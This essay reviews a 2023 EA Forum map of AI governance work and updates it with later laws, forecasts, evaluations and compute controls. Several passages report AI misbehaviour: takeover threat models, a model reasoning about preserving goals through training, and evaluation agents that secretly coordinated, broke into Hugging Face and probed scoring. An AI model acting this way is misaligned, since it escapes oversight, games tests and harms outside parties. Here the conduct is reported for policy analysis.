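# "A summary of current work in AI governance": the 2023 EA Forum post as a map of the field

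## The post, its scope and its four categories

AI governance is the set of norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence, together with the work of studying and shaping them. In the early 2020s a small community of researchers, funded mostly by private philanthropy, worked on the part concerned with extreme risks. Some of them wrote field maps, which sort the work into categories and show newcomers who does it. *A summary of current work in AI governance* is one such map. The pseudonymous user "constructive" posted it on 17 June 2023 on the EA Forum, the discussion board of the effective altruism movement, and on LessWrong, a rationality forum where people have long argued about AI risk.

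Both sites let readers vote posts up or down. Clarke's *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (2022) is an earlier map of the same field, and a copy of it stored in August 2026 lists the posts that link to it. On that list, Constructive's summary had 89 points on the EA Forum, the second-highest score, and 44 on LessWrong. LessWrong reserves its front page mainly for writing of lasting interest. A moderator there doubted that *A summary of current work in AI governance* qualified ("will it be of interest in 5 years?") but promoted it anyway because they liked summaries.

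The author had spent about half of the previous nine months learning about AI governance and AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). They had spent the other half working as a research assistant in compute governance, which means influencing AI development through the chips and data centres it needs. They had found good writing on what AI governance is, but little on what people in the field were currently doing. So they began to compile lines of work for their own use and turned them into a presentation. People who liked it suggested a blog post.

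The post opens with four disclaimers. The author had started in the field only about nine months before, and had not checked the text with any of the organisations it describes. They leaned toward the work of GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, because they followed that research organisation's output most closely. They also thought the list was far from comprehensive. The lack of checking by the organisations probably matters most to a reader today, because it means that every description of an organisation's aims is an outsider's impression. The gaps in the list are partly beyond any author's control, since much strategy work in this field stays unpublished. The legal researcher Matthijs Maas (2023) estimated that his literature review *Advanced AI Governance*, which has close to 800 footnotes, captured at most 70 percent of the work.

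### Scope and threat models

Constructive also takes the definition of the field from Maas. *Components of strategic clarity*, an earlier forum post by Maas, defines it as work that studies and shapes the local and global governance systems that affect present and future AI, in ways that benefit society over the long term. Governance systems include politics and informal norms as well as laws. Work must aim to benefit society to fit the definition, so lobbying to improve a company's quarterly results would not qualify.

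Constructive narrows this further and treats AI governance mainly as a way to prevent existential risks, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. They also say that "long-term" wrongly suggests decisions in the distant future, and mention "governance of advanced AI systems" as another name. Maas's November 2023 review also uses "advanced AI governance", and its definition includes a new aim, which is to help the world choose what role such systems should have and get through the transition.

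The author thought AI companies, more than governments, were making the most important decisions in AI governance at the time. The post argues that governments had hardly regulated AI yet, and that only half a dozen companies could train cutting-edge models, so anyone who could work with those companies could affect the important decisions. The only evidence the post gives for this is a list of consequential company decisions. The focus on companies helps explain why the post has five sub-headings for work on companies and three for work on governments.

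Before the map itself come five threat models, accounts of how AI could lead to a particular kind of catastrophe.

The first is takeover by an agentic AI system that pursues its own goals. Future systems might surpass humans at deception and strategic planning, have hostile goals, and permanently disempower humanity. The author notes that most AI safety research deals with this case. Loss of control through automation does not require such an agent. Market pressure leads companies and institutions to hand over more and more decisions to systems that optimise rough proxies for what people value, until nobody understands the overall system well enough to steer it. The author finds this scenario harder to convey and refers readers to Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*.

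Totalitarian lock-in begins with targeted misinformation and mass job losses, which could weaken democracies. Advanced AI might then give a dictator enough power to surveil people, suppress dissent and control information to stay in power indefinitely. AI could also make great power conflict more destructive by enabling new weapons such as advanced pathogens, and more likely through a military race or fear of a rival's lead. In the author's example, the Chinese government expects the United States to build artificial general intelligence within a few years and risks a war to stop it. The last threat model is conflict between AI systems with different goals, which could reach an unprecedented scale and might include the deliberate creation of vast suffering. Little had been written publicly about this threat as of 2023.

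Maas's review includes threat models similar to all five, and adds one missing from constructive's list, in which AI enables people to build biological weapons they could not otherwise have built. Constructive mentions pathogens only as weapons in a war between great powers. A bigger weakness is that, once the map begins, constructive seldom says which threat a given line of work is supposed to reduce. Clarke does make that connection, arguing that if most of the risk comes from misaligned AI agents, governance should concentrate on whoever will build them first. If progress comes in sudden jumps, Clarke argues, only a few actors will matter, and most of the value lies in influencing them.

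The post also does not separate present problems cleanly from future ones. Deepfakes had targeted politicians for years by 2023, and they are on the same continuum as the lock-in scenario. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has both near-term and long-term effects, and testing or auditing AI models helps with both current and later systems. This approach fits a little awkwardly with a scope limited to existential risk, but it lets the author include a good deal of ordinary technology policy.

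### Two ways to cut the field

The post divides the work into four categories. Strategy research investigates how AI is likely to develop and sets high-level goals for the rest of the field. Industry-focused work tries to improve decisions at AI companies. Government-focused work tries to improve what legislatures and executive branches do, including how they deal with other states. Field-building brings in people, money and attention.

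The author calls this division rough and gives no rule for it, but the categories mostly differ in whose decisions the work tries to improve. This rule fits the two middle categories best. Strategy research fits if the field's choice of its own priorities counts as a decision, and field-building fits loosely if the choices of funders and people looking for a career count too.

In an overview that constructive recommends, Clarke had sorted the same field by stage. Strategy research identifies high-level goals, and tactics research looks for plans to achieve them. Policy development turns a plan into a recommendation precise enough to hand to a policymaker. Advocates then work out whom to ask and when, and civil servants or companies implement the result. Field-building is separate from these stages. Clarke adds that the later stages should also inform the earlier ones, since researchers ought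 to consider what is politically feasible. Clarke guessed that around 60 people were then working in AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term effects.

Constructive's post keeps strategy research and field-building, the two ends of Clarke's map, and regroups the stages between them (tactics, policy development, advocacy and implementation) into two categories, one for companies and one for governments. Clarke had already separated corporate from government policy, but as a subdivision of the policy stages. Constructive's section on governments lists export controls already in force alongside international agreements that nobody had concluded, and the headings don't show how far along each one is. Clarke's headings do, but a reader who wants to know what people are asking of AI companies has to look through several stages.

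### The windfall clause on both maps

The windfall clause shows the difference. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate a significant part of any windfall, meaning extremely large profits that a company could not earn without fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. The donations should benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to the harms that the same AI causes. O'Keefe and colleagues offered the idea to start a debate and did not consider it a complete solution.

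Clarke treats work on the windfall clause as tactics research. The clause is a tool for distributing the benefits of AI, and its two high-level goals are to weaken the incentive to race for advanced AI and to reduce economic inequality. Constructive places it under work on companies, in a group called "improving corporate structures", because companies would have to make the promise. A promise about profits fits poorly there, since the group is mainly about better decision-making through model evaluation, internal testing and risk assessment. Clarke's post also links the clause to companies. Near the end, it lists alternative ways to divide the field, and the division by type of intervention uses the windfall clause as the example of "shifting corporate behaviour".

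Later events favour Clarke's division of the field in this case. A commenter on Clarke's overview doubted that any idea in AI governance had yet gone all the way from strategy to implementation. The windfall clause has since gone part of the way, in altered form. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic would commit 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund inside the company, if stockholders approve, and that OpenAI was also outlining ways to share its wealth. Anthropic's pledge is a stake in the company, whereas the clause would take effect only once profits became extreme. Neither company had decided who would choose the beneficiaries.

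Others want to reach a similar goal by law. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, payable in shares to a new sovereign wealth fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, had already compared taxes with the voluntary clause. They noted a worry that taxes might not be enough if a few companies captured monopoly profits, and described the clause as a middle way. The pledge and the bill belong in different categories on constructive's map, but on Clarke's they are rival plans for the same goal, at different stages.

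### Where the sorting rule strains

The author placed technical standards under companies because industry takes such a large part in writing them, but admitted in passing that the government section would have done as well. Their examples show the overlap. One is the work of CENELEC, a European standards body, on standards for the EU AI Act, where a law creates the need and engineers, many of them from companies, fill in the content. Another is the risk management framework of NIST, a US government agency. Maas had the same trouble in his review, where he lists standards organisations both among industry and academic actors and under their own heading.

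Other items don't fit the rule neatly, and the author doesn't comment on this. The post also lists model evaluations, which test what an AI model can do and how it tends to behave, under companies, although the author expects their results to inform regulation. It lists Oliver Guest's 2023 report on safety agreements between countries under both strategy research and international governance, and the Future of Life Institute's campaign against autonomous weapons under both international governance and field-building.

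The campaign points to a gap, because a rule based on whose decisions matter leaves little room for the public, and media campaigns are treated as a way to build the field. One commenter objected that the people who must live with the consequences had no voice, and suggested adding citizens' deliberation. Maas does count the public, civil society and the media among the actors who shape advanced AI.

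### Other maps for other questions

Constructive's map is most useful to a newcomer who wants to know what kinds of work are under way and whom each kind tries to influence. Three other maps from the same period are more useful for other questions.

A map of 17 activities, posted on the EA Forum in February 2022, is the one to consult on how an idea becomes a rule that engineers follow. It traces the path through research, lobbying and lawmaking to standards bodies, then to compliance and quality assurance staff inside the company, and finally to inspectors. It traces separate paths for rules that an industry or a single company sets for itself, and these show that standards are hard to classify because lawmakers and industry coalitions both turn to the same standards bodies. The map leaves out military matters, supply chains and trade, so it doesn't cover the chip export controls that constructive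 considers the most influential decision in compute governance.

Maas's review is far more thorough on what researchers have written about a given topic. He sorts the literature into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies options and work that proposes policies. In the second part, he takes up constructive's question of whose decisions matter, and distinguishes the actors, the levers each of them holds and the ways others might persuade them to use those levers. He includes the windfall clause there as a lever for the industry as a whole. Maas suggests that readers pick a theme and jump to it rather than read the review from the top. He had also commented on constructive's post with a link to a draft report and literature review.

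Igor Ivanov's list, also from 2023, describes what each organisation does and how it gains influence. It is useful for someone who wants to know whom to write to or where to apply. Ivanov called the list flawed and ranked the organisations by personal impression. He did not describe Google DeepMind's policy team because he could not work out from public sources what it was doing.

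## Strategy research and work on AI companies

Strategy research is meant to set priorities for the rest of the field. *A summary of current work in AI governance* lists three questions that were still open in 2023: where existential risk mainly comes from, how capable China is in AI, and whether militaries will want AI enough to launch huge projects of their own.

### Three open questions

For the first question, the post points to Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), written at Open Philanthropy, a large funder. Carlsmith splits the worry into six claims about the years up to 2070, and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

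1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform people at important tasks (65 percent).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy (40 percent).
4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause enormous damage (65 percent).
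5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost almost all control (40 percent).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

The product is about 5 percent, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. The format lets readers see which number they disagree with. Someone who now thinks the first claim is 95 percent likely gets about 7.5 percent, so rapid progress in capabilities alone doesn't change the answer much. People disagree more about the third and fifth claims. A common objection to chains like this is that people rarely give any single step a probability close to 100 percent, so a longer chain makes the danger look smaller.

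Others have put the question to many experts at once. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, drew on 272 of them. GovAI still does strategy research too, and has turned to the automation of AI research itself. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a GovAI working paper from September 2026, written with a Cambridge group, called *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*

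The question about China has a clearer answer than it had in 2023, when the post cited a GovAI report by Jeffrey Ding and Jenny Xiao on Chinese language models. Stanford University's annual AI Index found that the performance gap between the United States and China has essentially closed, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026). Models from the two countries had traded first place since early 2025, and Anthropic's best model led by 2.7 percent in March 2026. The gap closed while the United States outspent every other country on AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). However, a percentage lead is hard to convert into months, and this one doesn't account for models that companies haven't released.

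The best new evidence on military interest is a survey described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. Most respondents expect something like artificial general intelligence within a few years. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the project. These expectations don't show that any defence ministry plans the "megaprojects" constructive asked about.

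The post also cites a survey about the field's aims. In late 2022 Michael Aird and Max Räuker of Rethink Priorities, a think tank, sent their *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people they thought knew the field, and 107 replied. Respondents rated how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 possible goals. They also described their "theory of victory", or how they thought humanity could get through the arrival of advanced AI overall. The survey team became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy later in 2023.

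### A forecast for 2059

Constructive quotes one forecast with a specific date, a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2059, from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a small research group, contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at either of two major machine learning conferences in 2021 and received 738 responses, a 17 percent response rate.

"Human-level" is constructive's wording; the survey's term was "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Each gave either the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of such machines, or the chances they saw for three fixed dates. AI Impacts fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves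 with equal weight. The average reached 50 percent after 36.6 years.

The follow-up survey, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares this survey with the earlier rounds and gives the date from the 2022 round as 2060. The paper also reports a second version of the question, which asks when machines could take over every occupation.

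| Year with a 50 percent chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The two versions of the question cover nearly the same thing, since occupations are made up of tasks, yet the answers are 69 to 104 years apart. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. The answers also vary with the format. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and estimated the years put the 50 percent point for all tasks 17 years away, while those who were given years and estimated the probabilities put it 34 years away. AI Impacts warned in 2022 that its headline date was probably earlier than the full survey results would support, because it had not yet analysed the occupations question. constructive's one-line summary omits this warning.

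The questions about catastrophe have a similar problem. In 2022 the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A different group gave a median of 10 percent for the same outcome caused by loss of control over AI, although this is a special case of the first event and so can't be more likely. AI Impacts suggests that the difference may come from noise, or from the tendency to find a more detailed story more likely. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the 2023 version and reported that critics see the focus on speculative futures as a distraction from present harms.

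The wording stayed almost the same between rounds, so the change in forecasts is more informative than any single date. The task forecast moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen over the next year, when ChatGPT appeared.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains the newest comparable forecast. In April and May of that year, the institute asked its panel whether most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90 percent or more of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance and, if it happens, expected it in 2050. Among superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, the median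 date was 2047.

These dates must be adjusted before they can be compared with 2059, because they leave out the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century. The overall probability reaches 50 percent when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5 percent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50 percent in 2050 and 75 percent in 2065, so the overall date falls somewhere in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it comes from multiplying medians from two questions. It is still close to the date constructive quoted, even though the new definition leaves out physical work and is in that respect easier to meet.

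This is probably too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Experts also disagree widely. In a 2025 survey described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts gave an 81 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics, and another quarter gave only 30 percent.

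Some forecasters now expect far earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, their earliest median forecast for a superhuman researcher was just before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because of one report, and warn that their hurried modelling may contain errors. I would treat 2027 as a serious possibility that planners need to cover, and I take the panel's date as evidence that informed people still disagree widely.

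Other researchers in the post try to make forecasts without polling people. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* uses the human brain and evolution as reference points to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, and then estimates when someone could afford it. Epoch, a research institute, wrote a literature review of timelines and a study of whether developers will run out of training data. The institute is now called Epoch AI and also checks old forecasts. It runs a monthly survey of AI use in the United States (Epoch AI, 2026).

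Constructive also wanted surveys of the public, because they show which policies politicians can propose without seeming extreme. The range of such policies has widened. In five national polls, between 55 and 77 percent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each poll worded the question differently (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). In another survey, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

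### Whether a few companies are enough

The post's case for working with a few companies is that governments had hardly regulated AI and that only about half a dozen companies could train leading models.

The first premise holds less well now than it did in 2023. The European Union and California have laws in force that apply to developers of the most advanced models. Companies still decide what to train and when, but they now have some legal duties in doing so.

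The second premise holds up better, because the number of leading companies is still small. But all the companies in constructive's list of consequential decisions are American or American-owned, and Chinese models are close behind. A researcher who persuaded every company on that list would still leave out several that matter.

Even if both premises held, the argument would also require that these companies can be persuaded to change course. Akash doubts this in a forum comment, *Akash's Shortform*, arguing that people at AI companies have already thought a lot about advanced AI and that competition dominates their choices, while governments are still unsure what to do and more open to advice. In 2023, Rethink Priorities' AI team was also shifting somewhat from work on companies to work on governments.

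Company employees have since made much the same point. The 1,171 who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, arguing that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If the people with the most influence inside these companies are asking for outside help, that influence is probably worth less than constructive hoped.

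### Company decisions and company structures

Constructive's examples of important decisions include OpenAI's six-month wait before releasing GPT-4 and DeepMind's decision to stop releasing its models. In a current example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research.

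The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. An effect this small makes sense if research continues during the delay and other companies don't wait. The delay may have other benefits that an estimate in days doesn't capture, such as better security or an example for competitors. But the delay is a fair test of constructive's argument, since one of the handful of actors did what safety advocates want and by this estimate gained very little time.

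Work on company structures tries to improve how such decisions come about. The post's main survey here is *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), by Jonas Schuett and colleagues at GovAI. They sent 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do to 92 experts from companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. On average, the respondents agreed with every statement. Some 98 percent agreed with each of five practices:

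- assessing risks before release
- testing for dangerous capabilities
- audits by third parties
- restrictions on how people may use a model
- red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its flaws

With 51 respondents, 98 percent means everyone but one. The survey showed that none of these ideas was fringe, even among people inside the companies. It's weaker as a guide to priorities, because respondents could agree with everything without saying what they would give up. Companies now regularly document some of these practices. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, for example, cites a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 and several of Anthropic's system cards, which describe a model and its safety tests.

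From 2019, OpenAI capped investors' returns at a fixed multiple of their investment, 100 times for the earliest investors. Any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company, an arrangement similar to the windfall clause. OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025, when it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's board and received about 26 percent of the shares, with a right to more if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The foundation now receives only a shareholder's portion of the profits, however large they become, and investors keep the rest.

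### Model evaluations

Constructive called evals a comparatively new area and expected "significantly more attention" to it in the following months and years. AI Impacts' *My favorite AI governance research this year so far* argued for evals in 2023 on the grounds that developers need some way to know whether a training run or a release is safe, and outsiders need a way to check. Good tests could support voluntary rules first and laws later.

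The prediction was right. The post recommends a talk by Beth Barnes, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*. At the time, Barnes led an evals team at a nonprofit, and in late 2023 the team became independent as METR. Its best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The longest horizon at 80 percent reliability was 1.5 hours in April 2026. In early May, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR estimated the horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. By November METR was reporting horizons of up to 27 hours at the easier standard of 50 percent reliability, on a new set of harder tasks.

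It is less clear what to do with such numbers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) points out that nobody knows what time horizon would let an AI replace a company's software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would. METR (2025) had encountered the same disagreement, and worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters about what would follow if AI sped up AI research.

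METR has since begun to estimate how fast AI companies are progressing. It judged that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast to 2027 in response to this report. Evals fall under work on companies in constructive's map, but in this case they influenced strategy more than any survey did.

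Apollo Research, which had only published its plans when the 2023 post linked to it, now studies how models reason about their own training. In October 2026 it reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned about how its actions during training would shape later models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it inferred its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad ones. The British government also founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The United States set up a counterpart.

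Evals have also become a source of risk. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. A test of dangerous abilities has to let a model use them, so the safety of the test environment matters more as models improve.

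### Standards and publication norms

Technical standards turn general duties into procedures that engineers can follow. Constructive lists three efforts: the European standards for the EU AI Act, the NIST risk framework, and guidance on managing AI risk from ISO, the international standards body. The NIST and ISO documents are voluntary and appeared in 2023. That December, ISO added a standard for AI management systems, and companies can seek certification under it.

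The European work matters most, because a company that follows the official standards can presume that it meets the corresponding parts of the law. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Although the Act had already passed, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready.

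Publication norms guide what developers reveal about their research. The post cites Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who ask whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. In computer security, publishing a flaw often helps defenders because they can fix it quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that this may not carry over to AI, where some misuse exploits human behaviour or institutions that nobody can patch. Constructive thought the push for caution in publishing had partly worked, since OpenAI withheld most technical details of GPT-4 and DeepMind was releasing less.

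Leading American companies still keep the weights of their best models private (the weights are the trained numbers that make a model work). But the aim was to reduce how many actors have access to cutting-edge models, and the record on that is poor. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish the weights of strong models, and OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. Secrecy also depends on security, and Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

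## Work on governments

*A summary of current work in AI governance* divides work on governments into legislation, compute governance and international governance. The author admitted being "likely unaware of most" of the legislation under way in 2023. Much of this part of the post is now out of date, because governments have since passed laws that were only anticipated when it was written.

### The EU AI Act

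The post's main example is the EU AI Act, which was then still a draft. Constructive expected it to settle which uses of AI count as high-risk, what procedures developers must follow, and who is liable when an AI system causes harm. The first two expectations were right. The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, as the European Commission's *AI Act* explains. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, and regulates high-risk uses such as sorting job applications or scoring people for credit. But it gives injured people no right to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

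The post doesn't mention general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, although the rules for them matter most for existential risk. The Commission's original proposal of 2021 had no such rules. The European Parliament voted to add some three days before constructive posted. Under the final law, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that offers such a model in the EU must:

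- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to businesses that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

Developers of free, open-source models can be exempt from the first two duties.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (individual calculations). Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than the law presumes. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

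In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved some of the Act's dates.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | August 2027 | August 2028 |
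| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | none | December 2026 |

The delay happened because the technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. It matters less for constructive's purposes than it might seem. Before the change passed, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that it would not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

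Those powers let the Commission's AI Office demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the office sent the first of these formal requests on 24 August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. constructive had recommended the newsletter in 2023.

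The office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In November it co-signed an open letter saying that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. A team of 36 would probably find it hard to catch a company that understated its training compute or test results.

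Constructive also expected the Act to spread beyond Europe through the "Brussels effect". Foreign companies may follow EU rules everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper than two, and foreign governments may copy the rules. The evidence is stronger for companies than for governments. Most of the relevant developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that helps them show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If a company tests a model more carefully to meet EU rules, users elsewhere who use the same model also benefit. Companies can instead keep products out of the EU. Meta refused to sign the code, and in 2024 it withheld some of its models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation.

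South Korea has had an AI law since January 2026. It sets special duties for high-impact uses and for models that take very large amounts of computing to train. The law resembles the EU's, but that doesn't prove Korea copied it. The United States, where most of the AI companies are, opposes international regulation.

### Britain and the United States

The British plan that the post mentions, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (March 2023), proposed no new law. Each existing regulator would apply five principles, including safety and fairness, in its own sector. Constructive linked an earlier comment in which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, had asked for more caution. The Labour government promised in July 2024 to put requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill.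 Britain has instead built up its AI Security Institute, which depends on the companies' cooperation and can't block a release. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience also called for a national system for reporting AI incidents. The EU and California have since required developers of the most advanced models to make such reports.

The post has two sentences on the United States. One mentions a May 2023 Senate hearing at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that an agency should license the most capable models. In the other, constructive expects "legislative processes soon". This was literally right, since members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). As a forecast of a general law on advanced AI, it would have been too optimistic.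 Three and a half years after the post, Congress has passed only narrow measures, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025 against intimate images published without consent, including those made with AI.

In October 2023, President Biden issued an order requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold the EU later set. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

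The states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same 10^26 threshold. Developers above it must report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and follow what they publish. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect in January 2027.

Part of the debate in Washington is now whether a federal law should replace these state laws. A draft by two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override state laws but offers more in return. *Senate AI bill would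 let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a third proposal, from July, as a possible first comprehensive framework for the most advanced AI.

The November 2026 elections may help. Democrats won both chambers, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys that Uuk cites. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the result could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Trump can still veto a bill, and he has called existential risk from AI a "hoax". A weak federal law that overrode California's could also leave the country with less regulation than it has now.

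### The argument for governing chips

The post gives the argument for compute governance in only two sentences. Written out in full, it has four steps:

1. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of calculations, which only a large number of specialised, expensive chips can do in a reasonable time.
2. These chips are physical objects in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Outsiders can detect and count them, and sellers can refuse to supply them. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy and hide.
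3. Very few firms can make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits.
4. A government with influence over these firms can therefore affect who is able to train advanced models.

Governments have acted on this argument by denying chips to rivals and by using the amount of training computation to decide which models to regulate.

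The export controls that the post describes as so influential began on 7 October 2022. The United States required a licence, which it would normally refuse, to sell chips to China if they exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of connections to other chips. It also restricted equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections and so stayed within the rules. In October 2023 the government closed this gap by dropping the connection test, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. In December 2024 the government extended the controls to the fast memory that AI chips need.

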